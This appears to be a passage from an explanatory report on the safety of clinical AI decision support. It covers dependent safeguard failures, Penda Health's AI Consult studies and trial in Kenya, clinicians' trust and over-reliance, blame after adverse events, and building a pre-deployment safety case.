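Safeguards can fail together just because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose 800 of 1,000 errors are obvious and 200 are subtle, and a clinician and a pharmacist each catch 95% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. The clinician misses 40 obvious errors and 160 subtle ones. Of these, the pharmacist misses 2 obvious errors and 128 subtle ones, so 130 get past both. Tested separately, each would catch 80% of all errors, and multiplying their miss rates would predict that only 40 get through. The actual number is more than three times as high because most of the errors the clinician lets through are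 subtle, and the pharmacist catches only 35% of them overall.

Checks also become dependent when one person's conclusion influences the next. Hospitals often ask two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, describes observations in which nurses followed the double-checking rule more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. A clinician who sees an AI recommendation before forming her own view is much like the second nurse.

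A common-cause failure is more abrupt, because one cause disables several safeguards at once. Suppose a patient's weight is wrong in the electronic record. The AI tool uses that weight to calculate a dose, the interface check uses it to set the permitted range, and the clinician and pharmacist both use it to review the result, so a dangerous dose passes every check.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, treats this case mathematically. For two safeguards, the calculation amounts to:

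chance that both fail = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂

Here c is the chance that a common cause defeats both checks, and q₁ and q₂ are the chances that each fails for its own reasons. If the clinician misses 20% of errors and the pharmacist misses 10%, and their failures are independent, both will miss 2% of errors. If a shared wrong entry also causes both to miss the error in 5% of cases, the rate rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 6.9%. Even if the pharmacist made no mistakes of his own, the rate would still be 5%.

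A common cause of failure matters more as the individual safeguards improve or multiply. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which covers AI safety in general, gives an example equivalent to ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If they are independent, all ten fail once in ten billion times. But if a single cause could defeat all of them once in a thousand times, the risk of all ten failing would be about one in a thousand, which is ten million times higher.

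Dependence between checks can also make a hospital safer. A clinician who examines the patient and a pharmacist who looks up drug interactions may catch different errors, so fewer may get past both than multiplying their miss rates would predict. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends designing for such differences, with safeguards that measure different things or use separate technologies and power sources. For example, a nurse could reweigh the patient before a high-risk dose. A second AI model that read the same record would add much less, because it would rely on the same recorded weight, even if it was wrong. The Therac-25 needed an independent turntable sensor for the same reason.

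### Corrections that bring new errors

A patient is still at risk after an error is caught, because care continues after the correction. In their replay of hospital admissions, published in November 2026, Chen and colleagues also tested what AI systems did after someone pointed out a mistake. They took 150 cases, 50 from each of their three sets of records, and stopped each at the AI's first serious error. They then re-ran the next two decisions from that point with different kinds of feedback.

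When the system heard only that its decision was unacceptable and that it should reconsider, it resolved the error in 24.8% of cases. A structured correction that stated the problem, the right action and the reason raised this to 73.6%. The same correction in ordinary prose did about as well (72.6%), so the content mattered and the format did not. But many of the cases that the structured correction repaired still ended badly:

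| Result of a structured correction | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Error resolved, with a sound decision and no new unsafe problem (safe recovery) | 39.6% |
| Error resolved, but a new potentially unsafe problem followed | 21.4% |
| Error resolved, but the new decision was still not defensible | 12.6% |
| Error not resolved | 26.4% |

A hospital that counted an error as resolved once the AI accepted the correction would therefore report nearly twice as many successes as there were safe recoveries.

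New unsafe problems followed 30.2% of structured corrections and 19.7% of bare rejections, though the true difference could be anywhere from about 2 to 19 percentage points. Few corrections were risky in themselves, but Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept applying corrections after newer evidence had made them out of date. For example, a doctor might correct the AI for omitting a blood thinner, and the AI might keep recommending the drug after a test the next day shows internal bleeding. In support of this explanation, claims that lacked backing from the latest evidence accounted for 21% of the new problems after corrections, compared with 13% after bare rejections.

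These results also come from replayed records. Ten of the raters judged whether the same 50 errors carried moderate or severe potential harm, and they agreed little (0.16 on a version of the kappa scale). The gap between 73.6% and 39.6% is large enough to take seriously, but another panel might well produce different figures for both.

### Harmful and helpful advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and treat people independently. In February 2024 Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. When a clinician clicked a button, OpenAI's GPT-4o read their notes and commented on the diagnosis and treatment.

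In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) examined how clinicians used this version between July and September 2024. Clinicians consulted it in 46.8% of 78,366 visits, so it could not have affected the rest. A panel of Kenyan physicians then reviewed 1,469 records in which clinicians had asked for the tool's most comprehensive feedback. The panel identified the 115 harmful recommendations that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, and classed 37 as major safety concerns and 78 as minor. The most common problems were unsuitable medicines (54) and the omission of a critical possible diagnosis (37).

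AI Consult also had many chances to help, because the panel found a safety concern in the clinician's own first notes in 547 records.

| | Harmful AI advice | Safety concern in the clinician's first notes |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 115 | 547 |
| Clinician fully adopted the advice, or the AI's advice fully removed the risk | 25 | 67 |
| Clinician partly adopted the advice, or the AI's advice partly removed the risk | 42 | 51 |
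| Total | 67 | 118 |
| Share of records | 58% | 22% |

The paper's abstract labels all 118 records as "fully mitigated", but its table combines full and partial mitigation, which the text splits into 67 and 51 records respectively. The 118 are 8.0% of all the records reviewed and 22% of the 547 with a safety concern. The 547 is uncertain, because another row of the table implies that 666 records contained some initial risk, which would make the share 18%.

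AI Consult reduced a risk in more records than it added one. But clinicians stopped only 42% of the harmful advice, about half the rate of the clinician in the invented example before staff came to rely on the tool. In 362 records, they kept to a potentially harmful plan although the tool had offered useful guidance.

The counting method may explain part of this contrast. When the researchers re-examined the 37 major concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as the AI endorsing an unsuitable treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who then changes nothing can count as having adopted harmful advice, whereas she has to change her plan to benefit from helpful advice. Many of the 37 were also matters of judgement, and a single reviewer had flagged ten of them.

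Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the cases with harmful advice and found no resulting harm to patients. The 67 adopted recommendations therefore appear to have been near misses, but 67 cases are too few to rule out a modest risk. If 4.4% of such cases led to harm, there would be about a one in twenty chance of finding none among 67. Since clinicians adopted harmful advice in 4.6% of the records, a 4.4% risk would mean about 20 harmed patients in every 10,000 similar consultations. The team could also have missed patients who took their problem to another clinic.

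### Better notes and uncertain benefits

In January 2025 Penda introduced a second version that ran automatically as clinicians filled in the record. It showed green when it found no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one, and clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing. Penda had first considered running the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward about changing it.

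Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit in which every step worked. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert from the AI tool prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She listened, heard a whooshing sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time and says they are rarely wrong.

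*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a quality-improvement project that studied this version across 39,849 visits (the paper's group counts add up to 39,579). Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The drop in treatment errors equals about one fewer visit with such an error in every 14.

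In the first month the tool made much less difference. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as among the other clinicians, whose alerts the software recorded but did not display. Penda then made the software faster, coached its staff and showed clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group. Unlike in the invented example, Penda got more protection from the same model by changing how people worked with it.

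Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the project, five about patients in the comparison group and seven about patients in the AI group. Each group included a death that the alerts might have helped to prevent. The patient in the comparison group was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician could not see the red alerts. The patient in the AI group was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but at that early stage they did not reliably appear on the screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Korom and colleagues found no report in which the tool's advice had created a new risk.

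The AI had no clear effect on how patients felt. About a week later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda had answers from fewer than 40% of patients. Patients' behaviour can also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Those given an unsuitable medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only suitable ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

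OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. A bigger problem is that the physicians rated only the notes. AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the documentation rather than the care.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two clinics in Nigeria write a care plan for each of 660 patients and revise it after feedback from a language model. A physician examined the same patient and later assessed both versions without knowing which was which. Academic doctors who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their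 plans closer to the physician's.

The result means that a hospital should not accept better notes as proof of better care. It does not show that AI Consult's benefits were illusory, because the Nigerian health workers used a different tool and did not treat the patients themselves.

### What the randomised trial found

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patients' health directly. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, then enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned the patients, and physicians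 who did not know the patient's group decided which cases counted as failures.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). Before adjustment, the odds of failure (patients whose treatment failed divided by all other patients) were 1.08 times as high in the AI group as in the control group. After adjustment, the estimated odds were lower in the AI group, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

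The two figures can point in opposite directions because the researchers randomised clinicians, not patients, which left the clinics unevenly split between the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If failures were more common at the clinics that supplied more of the AI group, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. The published tables do not include failure rates for each clinic, but an invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

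| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

Patients in the AI group do better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of them attend the clinic with sicker patients. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The trial's analysis accounted for it by allowing the underlying failure rate to differ between clinics and between clinical officers.

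The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it depends on a statistical model with little data for each clinician, about two failures per clinical officer (196 among 103). The estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. On either figure, the trial did not show that the tool reduced treatment failure. The range that Agweyu and colleagues consider plausible runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

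The physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. They judged 918 to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 cases. Because clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, at least 521 of the 716 unjustified responses involved following it partly or not at all. In this trial, clinicians more often failed to use good advice than gave in to bad advice, though some may have had reasons they did not write down.

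During the trial, a wrong setting in the electronic record system briefly gave some clinicians in the control group access to AI Consult. This affected 45 consultations, or 0.4%, before staff corrected the setting. Giving the control group access makes the two groups look more alike, but 45 consultations are too few to explain the result.

### What the trial was too small to detect

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit or a small increase in serious harm. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or were admitted to hospital. The adjusted odds ratio for these events was also 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have cut them by more than two-thirds or nearly doubled them. An independent review found that AI Consult had not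 caused any of these events. The researchers acknowledge that the lack of a difference between the groups does not establish that the tool is equally safe.

Co-author Bilal Mateen told NPR, in a story that Michigan Public carried, that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. That is 14 times as many as this one enrolled. The story also reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure restates the adjusted odds ratio, and a reader could easily miss that the AI group had slightly more failures in the raw counts.

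Two weeks is also too short to see the effects of some errors. A missed cancer or poorly controlled blood pressure may do no visible damage for months. Some benefits also take longer to appear, such as those from treating a heart defect that a clinician would otherwise have overlooked.

As in the earlier project, the notes improved. Among 2,000 records the panel reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were both about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. Better plans may have had little effect on treatment failure because most patients in primary care recover anyway. The Nigerian results suggest that the notes may instead have improved more than the care did. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations.

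### Measured links and modelled ones

Researchers have measured AI Consult's harmful outputs, clinicians' responses to them, changes in the notes and patients' health. Few clinical AI tools have such a complete record, but it covers only two versions of the tool, both built on GPT-4o, in one company's clinics. Newer models may well give harmful advice less often, but clinicians will not necessarily become better at recognising the harmful advice that remains.

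The published results do not follow a wrong output through several safeguards. Penda's clinics have their own pharmacies and laboratories, but the studies do not report how many of the clinicians' mistakes a pharmacist or a test result later caught. They therefore estimate how often clinicians miss harmful advice, but not m₂ or m₃, and the cumulative risk depends on all three.

Researchers have tried to fill this gap with models, but their results conflict even on whether adding AI helps. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) considers a person who finds 80% of hazards and an AI that finds 70%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 6%, which is 14 percentage points less than the person alone. If the AI finds only hazards that the person would have found anyway, they still miss 20% and the AI adds nothing. If it finds everything that the person misses, they miss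 nothing. The overlap between their misses matters most, but the calculation only assumes it. The paper also cites clinical research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, a cut of 45%, compared with 70% in the modelled case with independent misses.

*The Competence Shadow* (2026) reaches the opposite result for engineers who review an AI's safety analysis. It assumes that the AI's framing leads them to consider only 80% of the possible failures, that they spend most of their effort checking what the AI found, and that they have 40% less time. Under these assumptions, the final analysis is 20% worse than one by people working alone. The paper proposes that people complete their own analysis before they see the AI's. The evidence on nurses' double checks makes a decline believable, but the 20% figure comes entirely from the assumptions.

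A hospital could measure the dependence by planting known errors in simulated cases, passing each case through the whole chain of staff and recording who catches each error. It would need many errors, because at the catch rates in the first example, only about ten out of 100 would be left for the pharmacist to catch, too few to tell reliably whether he catches 90% of them or 60%.

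## How failures damage or distort trust

In the invented dosing example, more errors reached patients once staff relied on the tool. Trust can therefore cause failures as well as result from them. Clinicians who trust a tool too much stop checking it, while those who trust it too little ignore advice that would have helped. Both groups also find fewer of its faults, so the hospital learns less about how well the tool works.

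### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on something, while trustworthiness is how much that thing deserves to be depended on. A polished interface can raise trust in a tool that has not improved, and one embarrassing mistake can lower trust in a tool that is still more accurate than its users.

Clinicians and patients place their trust in different things. A radiologist who uses an AI image reader every day forms her own view of it. Her patient may never see the tool, and depends on her, the hospital that bought it and the health system that allowed it. In the survey *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis*, 96% of patients trusted a radiologist to evaluate their scans and 52% trusted a computer program. If a computer made the diagnosis, 91% wanted a radiologist to take a second look.

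Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with a tool's reliability, so a clinician may need to rely on the same tool for some patients and not for others. Suppose an AI tool reads 90% of ordinary chest X-rays correctly, but only 60% of those from patients who have had lung surgery. A radiologist reads 80% of each group correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the tool will be right in 69% of their disagreements over ordinary X-rays, which is (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), but in only 27% of those over surgical patients. She should lean towards the tool in the first group and towards her own judgement in the second. She would trust the tool too much if she followed it in both groups, and too little if she gave up on it altogether after seeing it fail on several surgical patients.

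Clinicians' stated trust in a tool can differ from how they use it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 invented cases each, with AI recommendations that were right in ten cases and wrong in 11. Participants rated their trust in the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them. They also rejected 16% of the right ones. A hospital that only surveyed its staff about trust would have concluded that they could tell good advice from bad, and missed how much bad advice they accepted. The participants came from a paid online panel and nobody verified their qualifications, so the exact rates may not apply to a real clinic.

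Dermatologists in another online experiment, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, mostly made the opposite mistake of relying too little on the AI. When their own answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). The dermatologists formed a view before seeing the AI's advice, while Choudhury and colleagues' participants saw the case and the advice together, which may explain part of the contrast. The dermatologists were also specialists working in their own field.

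### When visible errors lead people to ignore good advice

Distrust of a clinical AI tool can reinforce itself. When staff see the tool make mistakes, they rely on it less and so ignore some of its correct advice too. Fewer patients benefit, and the tool begins to look useless. Staff who have stopped using it have little reason to report its faults, so the faults that caused the distrust are less likely to be fixed.

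The first step has good experimental support outside medicine. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five experiments with 2,367 people. Participants forecast how well business students had done or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. Before choosing, each participant saw how the model had performed, how the person had performed, both, or neither.

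The model outperformed people in every experiment, with people's errors 15% to 29% larger in the student task and 90% to 97% larger in the airline task. Yet in all four experiments that made the comparison, participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. In three of the four, this was true even of those who had seen it beat the human forecaster. Seeing the model's errors lowered participants' confidence in it every time, but seeing a person's larger errors significantly lowered confidence in the person only once. The participants were mostly students and online workers who made a single all-or-nothing choice, whereas a clinician can accept a tool's advice for one patient and reject it for the next.

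Evidence from health care is more mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes cases in which trust collapsed after errors even though the tool was performing as well as people should have expected. But when Choudhury and colleagues told participants after each case whether the AI had been right, trust fell by only about half a point over 21 cases, even though more than half of the advice was wrong. It fell in only one of the two sets of cases they used.

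Trust also seems to depend on the kind of error. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, trust dropped most when the AI raised a false alert after a pharmacist had correctly accepted a medicine, a mistake the pharmacist could easily see. A missed problem does not reduce trust in a tool until somebody discovers it. Staff may therefore judge an alarm mainly by its false alerts, even if the problems it misses are more dangerous.

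Patients may be less forgiving of a machine than of a doctor. Women interviewed in Sweden for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from an AI, because people make mistakes. Two of them gave a better reason, that an AI could repeat the same error across many patients. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* cites two studies in which patients felt that people learn from their mistakes in a way AI cannot, which makes trust harder to repair. Developers can correct a model, but patients cannot easily tell when they have.

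Distrust can also make a tool less accurate. *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* (Cambridge Judge Business School) describes a 2026 experiment by Reis and colleagues in which people reported symptoms for a fictional medical assessment. Those who thought they were writing to an AI gave poorer descriptions than those who thought they were writing to a doctor. A chatbot that receives less information will probably give worse advice, and tests that give the model complete descriptions would not reveal this.

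The later steps of this loop have less support. Staff at Duke learned to dismiss a sepsis warning, and clinicians in the Kenyan trial failed to use good advice more often than they deferred to bad advice, but neither case shows that earlier errors were the reason. It is even harder to establish whether distrust then reduces reporting. In a June 2026 UK government report of evidence for the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, health professionals described a limited ability to capture incidents and near misses involving AI. If reports fell at a hospital with that problem, it could not tell whether there were fewer errors or staff were reporting fewer of them.

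### When success leads people to stop checking

A long run of good results can be just as misleading. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs a month, and 20 of them are wrong every month. Staff check a random selection and spot every error in it. As their confidence grows, they check fewer outputs.

| | Outputs checked | Errors found | Errors missed | Errors found per 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
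| First month | 500 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Sixth month | 200 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| Twelfth month | 50 | 1 | 19 | 2 |

Nearly twice as many errors would be getting through, but a manager who counted only the errors found would see a 90% improvement and might cut checking further. The last column avoids this misreading because it accounts for how much checking staff did. With only 50 checks a month, though, that figure would vary widely by chance.

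The Therac-25's long record of uneventful treatments created false confidence in the machine. Research on clinical AI suggests a similar risk, linking automation bias to consistently accurate models.

Staff at Penda Health's Kenyan clinics also became more confident with time. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* covers the first eight months of the AI Consult tool, from February 2024, and draws on interviews and focus groups with 42 staff, 26 of them clinical officers. Use rose from 4% to 47% of visits. Staff largely believed and valued the tool's responses, though they wanted several improvements. The study recommends localising such tools to reflect clinical guidelines. Advice that doesn't fit local practice could plausibly damage confidence, since a clinician who receives a suggestion she cannot follow has reason to doubt the next one. Any such damage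 did not stop confidence from growing in these clinics.

Clinicians gave feedback on the tool in 31% of cases, and 99.5% of it was positive. Over the 56,050 visits in which they used it, that would amount to about 17,400 pieces of feedback, with fewer than 100 that were not positive. Yet the physicians who reviewed consultations from three of the same months found harmful advice in 7.8% of them. The two groups of consultations differ, and a clinician may approve of a response that contains one bad suggestion, but the gap is wide enough that a hospital should not rely on users' ratings to find dangerous advice.

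An organisation can encourage excessive trust without meaning to. The UK report draws on discussions with 117 people from 31 professional and provider organisations. Participants thought staff were more likely to trust AI too much when they were short of time or when a tool seemed to have official backing. They also said junior staff in particular might not feel safe challenging the AI.

### Who gets the blame

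People tend to blame a hospital more for an adverse event (an injury caused by medical care, not by the patient's disease) if AI was involved. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments. The first had 299 participants, nearly all from the United Kingdom. They rated the hospital's responsibility at 4.67 on average when only a doctor was involved, 5.10 when a doctor and AI worked together, and 5.80 when AI acted alone. The gap between the lowest and highest ratings is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large for an experiment of this kind. Participants' stated likelihood of complaining or taking legal action rose in the same order.

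The second experiment had 602 participants, mostly from the United Kingdom and the United States, and distinguished between three ways a doctor could work with AI. Higher ratings mean more responsibility or a greater likelihood of acting.

| Who was involved | Hospital's responsibility | Complaint | Legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| AI did the main task, with limited oversight by a doctor | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
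| AI produced an output, then a doctor reviewed it | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| A doctor combined the AI's input with an independent assessment | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Doctor alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Having a doctor review the AI's output, the usual form of human in the loop, did not significantly reduce blame compared with AI alone. Blame and complaints fell only when the doctor also assessed the case independently. Even then, the drop in legal action was not statistically significant. All of these participants were reacting to an imagined event, and many people who say they would sue never do.

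Doctors may face a different danger if they disagree with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. With no AI involved, 56.3% sided with the patient in the brain case, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. When AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the lead author, Michael Bernstein, warns that a radiologist who misses something AI correctly found could be worse off than one who misses it without AI.

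*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports similar concerns from researchers about malpractice suits. Doctors who fear being sued for disagreeing with AI have a reason to follow advice they doubt, as some radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would. Their hospital might then mistake fear of blame for trust in the tool.

### What patients and the public ask for

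The UK report brings together several studies of what people would need in order to trust AI in health care.

| Research | Participants | Main requests and findings |
|---|---|---|
| Online workshops, March 2026 | 26 people: 11 aged 16 to 25, nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability | Plain-language information, evidence that AI improves care, a person to speak to and a way to opt out |
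| Three-stage workshops, March to April 2026 | 75 members of the public in England and Wales | Accuracy, effectiveness and human oversight, with closer scrutiny of riskier tools and continuous monitoring |
| Survey, 2025 | 8,000 members of the public | Safety, evidence and human checks before speed or convenience |
| Survey, December 2025 | 2,214 adults | Less acceptance of every use of AI when human oversight was removed, and least acceptance of AI that sets priorities between patients |

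In the workshops, people with a learning disability said that a serious mistake could easily destroy trust, and they wanted firm limits on AI in high-stakes decisions. Carers worried that AI would not understand a patient's emotional circumstances. All three groups cared more about who would be accountable for harm than about how a model worked. A patient in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said, "There has to be a physician behind it." The physicians in that study accepted the responsibility but pointed out that they do not control how the tools work.

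Some of these expectations will be hard to meet. Many respondents to the December survey thought AI must be at least as safe as the best health professionals, and a minority thought it would never be safe enough. A tool that matched an average doctor could help a clinic with no specialist and still fall short of the standard many respondents set. Human oversight was the most consistent request, but the experiments on wrong advice show that having a doctor present protects patients less than they probably think.

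American surveys also find a good deal of distrust. Scimex's *Most patients don't trust that AI will be used safely* describes a 2023 survey of about 2,000 people. University of Michigan's *Adults don’t trust health care to use AI responsibly and without harm* reports that 65.8% had low trust in their health care system to use AI responsibly, and 57.7% had low trust in it to make sure an AI tool would not harm them. In January 2025, another team showed 1,276 American adults fictitious advertisements for doctors. Open Minds' *Public Has Negative Perceptions Of AI Use In Health Care Settings* reports that participants rated doctors who were said to use AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic than doctors whose advertisements did not mention it, even when the AI did only administrative work. The British and American researchers asked different questions, so their results cannot be used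 to compare how trusting the two publics are.

### Whether distrust spreads

A failure in one tool might lower trust in other tools, or in the hospital that chose it. The evidence is clearest that trust in an institution affects trust in its tools. Americans with more trust in their health system were more likely to trust its use of AI. In the UK's December survey, people trusted health advice from a language model considerably more if it came through the NHS or a health professional. People can therefore trust a tool because of the institution behind it, before the tool has been shown to be reliable.

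The studies of blame and of doctors' advertisements suggest that AI can also reduce trust in a hospital or doctor. But none of them followed patients after a real failure or tested whether people who had seen one tool fail became warier of another. That wariness would be reasonable if the failure revealed careless buying or poor monitoring, because the same managers probably chose the other tools, but less so if the fault was specific to one product. Hospitals could study this by comparing how often staff follow the advice of their other tools before and after one fails publicly.

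Most research on public attitudes also concerns hypothetical uses of AI, including most of the 32 British studies reviewed in the UK report. The evidence from working clinics, such as the Kenyan figures, mainly covers how often staff use AI tools and what they think of them. It does not trace the whole sequence from a known error, through changes in trust and later decisions, to another injury. Each trust loop is therefore plausible, but only some of its steps have been measured.

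### Whether raising trust is the right aim

Persuading people to trust a tool that does not deserve it will make care more dangerous. Some advice to hospitals could have this effect. Cambridge Judge Business School suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process with doctors. This description is accurate, and patients gain a safeguard, when doctors make their own assessment first. But if doctors have three minutes to approve the software's output, the public would judge the hospital more leniently because of a safeguard that patients don't have.

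Even a fairly accurate tool can do more harm when people trust it more. Suppose reassuring messages make staff 10 percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation, and the tool is right 95% of the time. For every 1,000 recommendations, staff would accept 95 more right ones and five more wrong ones. If each wrong one accepted does 20 times as much harm as each right one does good, the extra harm (5 × 20 = 100) outweighs the extra benefit (95).

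Hospitals can't simply encourage suspicion, because distrust also does harm, as when the dermatologists rejected correct advice. Alamoudi and colleagues argue that explanations should help staff calibrate their trust, not persuade them. They recommend showing the main reasons for a tool's advice and how uncertain it is, and keeping explanations consistent for nearly identical patients. Hospitals can judge such changes by measuring separately how often staff accept right and wrong advice. A change is an improvement if staff accept more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, however accurate the tool is and even if they report no more trust in it than before.

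## Building the case for safety before a tool goes live

In England, both the manufacturer and the hospital are expected to make a safety case, a structured argument that an AI tool is acceptably safe, before clinicians begin to rely on it. The best evidence comes from a series of tests that starts with old records and, for the most important tools, ends with a trial on patients.

### A safety case for a sepsis alert

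A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this alert is safe enough for our adult wards". Its evidence consists of test results, records and observations, and its argument is the reasoning that links them to the claim. The context is the setting where the claim should hold, including the version of the tool, the patients and the staff who respond to the alert. Assumptions are statements the author relies on without proving.

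Suppose a hospital wants to introduce a sepsis alert. The software scores every adult inpatient from bedside observations and blood results, and a high score sends an alert to the rapid response nurse. The main claim of the hospital's safety case is that patients with sepsis will get treatment at least as soon as they do now, and that nobody else will wait longer for urgent help. The hospital argues that this will be true if four narrower claims are.

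| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Data: the scores use correct, up-to-date results | A comparison of 300 live scores with patients' charts | The laboratory will keep its present units and codes |
| Model: the alert catches at least 60% of sepsis cases, and at least one alert in five is right | A test on last year's records from the same wards | This year's patients resemble last year's |
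| Staff response: a nurse starts checking the patient within 30 minutes of 95% of alerts | A week of practice alerts | Staff will treat real alerts in the same way |
| Capacity: one nurse can check every alert and still answer other urgent calls | A forecast of 24 alerts a day at 20 minutes each, or eight hours' work in 24 | Alerts arrive evenly through the day |

The last assumption is false. Most blood results on these wards arrive in the morning, so 12 of the 24 alerts come between 8 and 10 a.m., one every ten minutes. Each check takes 20 minutes, so the nurse falls ten minutes further behind with every alert. She reaches the first four patients within 30 minutes, but the twelfth waits 110 minutes. At least eight of the 24 alerts miss the limit, so she meets it for at most 67%. The practice week didn't reveal the problem because the trainers sent the alerts one at a time.

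The data and the model are fine, but two of the four claims fail because nobody recorded when the alerts would arrive. Raising the threshold would reduce alerts, but the tool might then catch fewer than 60% of sepsis cases, which would make the model claim fail too. Adding a second nurse from 8 to 10 a.m. would solve the problem without changing the model.

Evidence from another hospital can leave a similar gap, as the widely differing thresholds for Epic's second sepsis model showed. Hazard analysis methods such as STPA can help a hospital find such gaps, but someone still has to collect the missing evidence.

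### AMLAS, a method for the model

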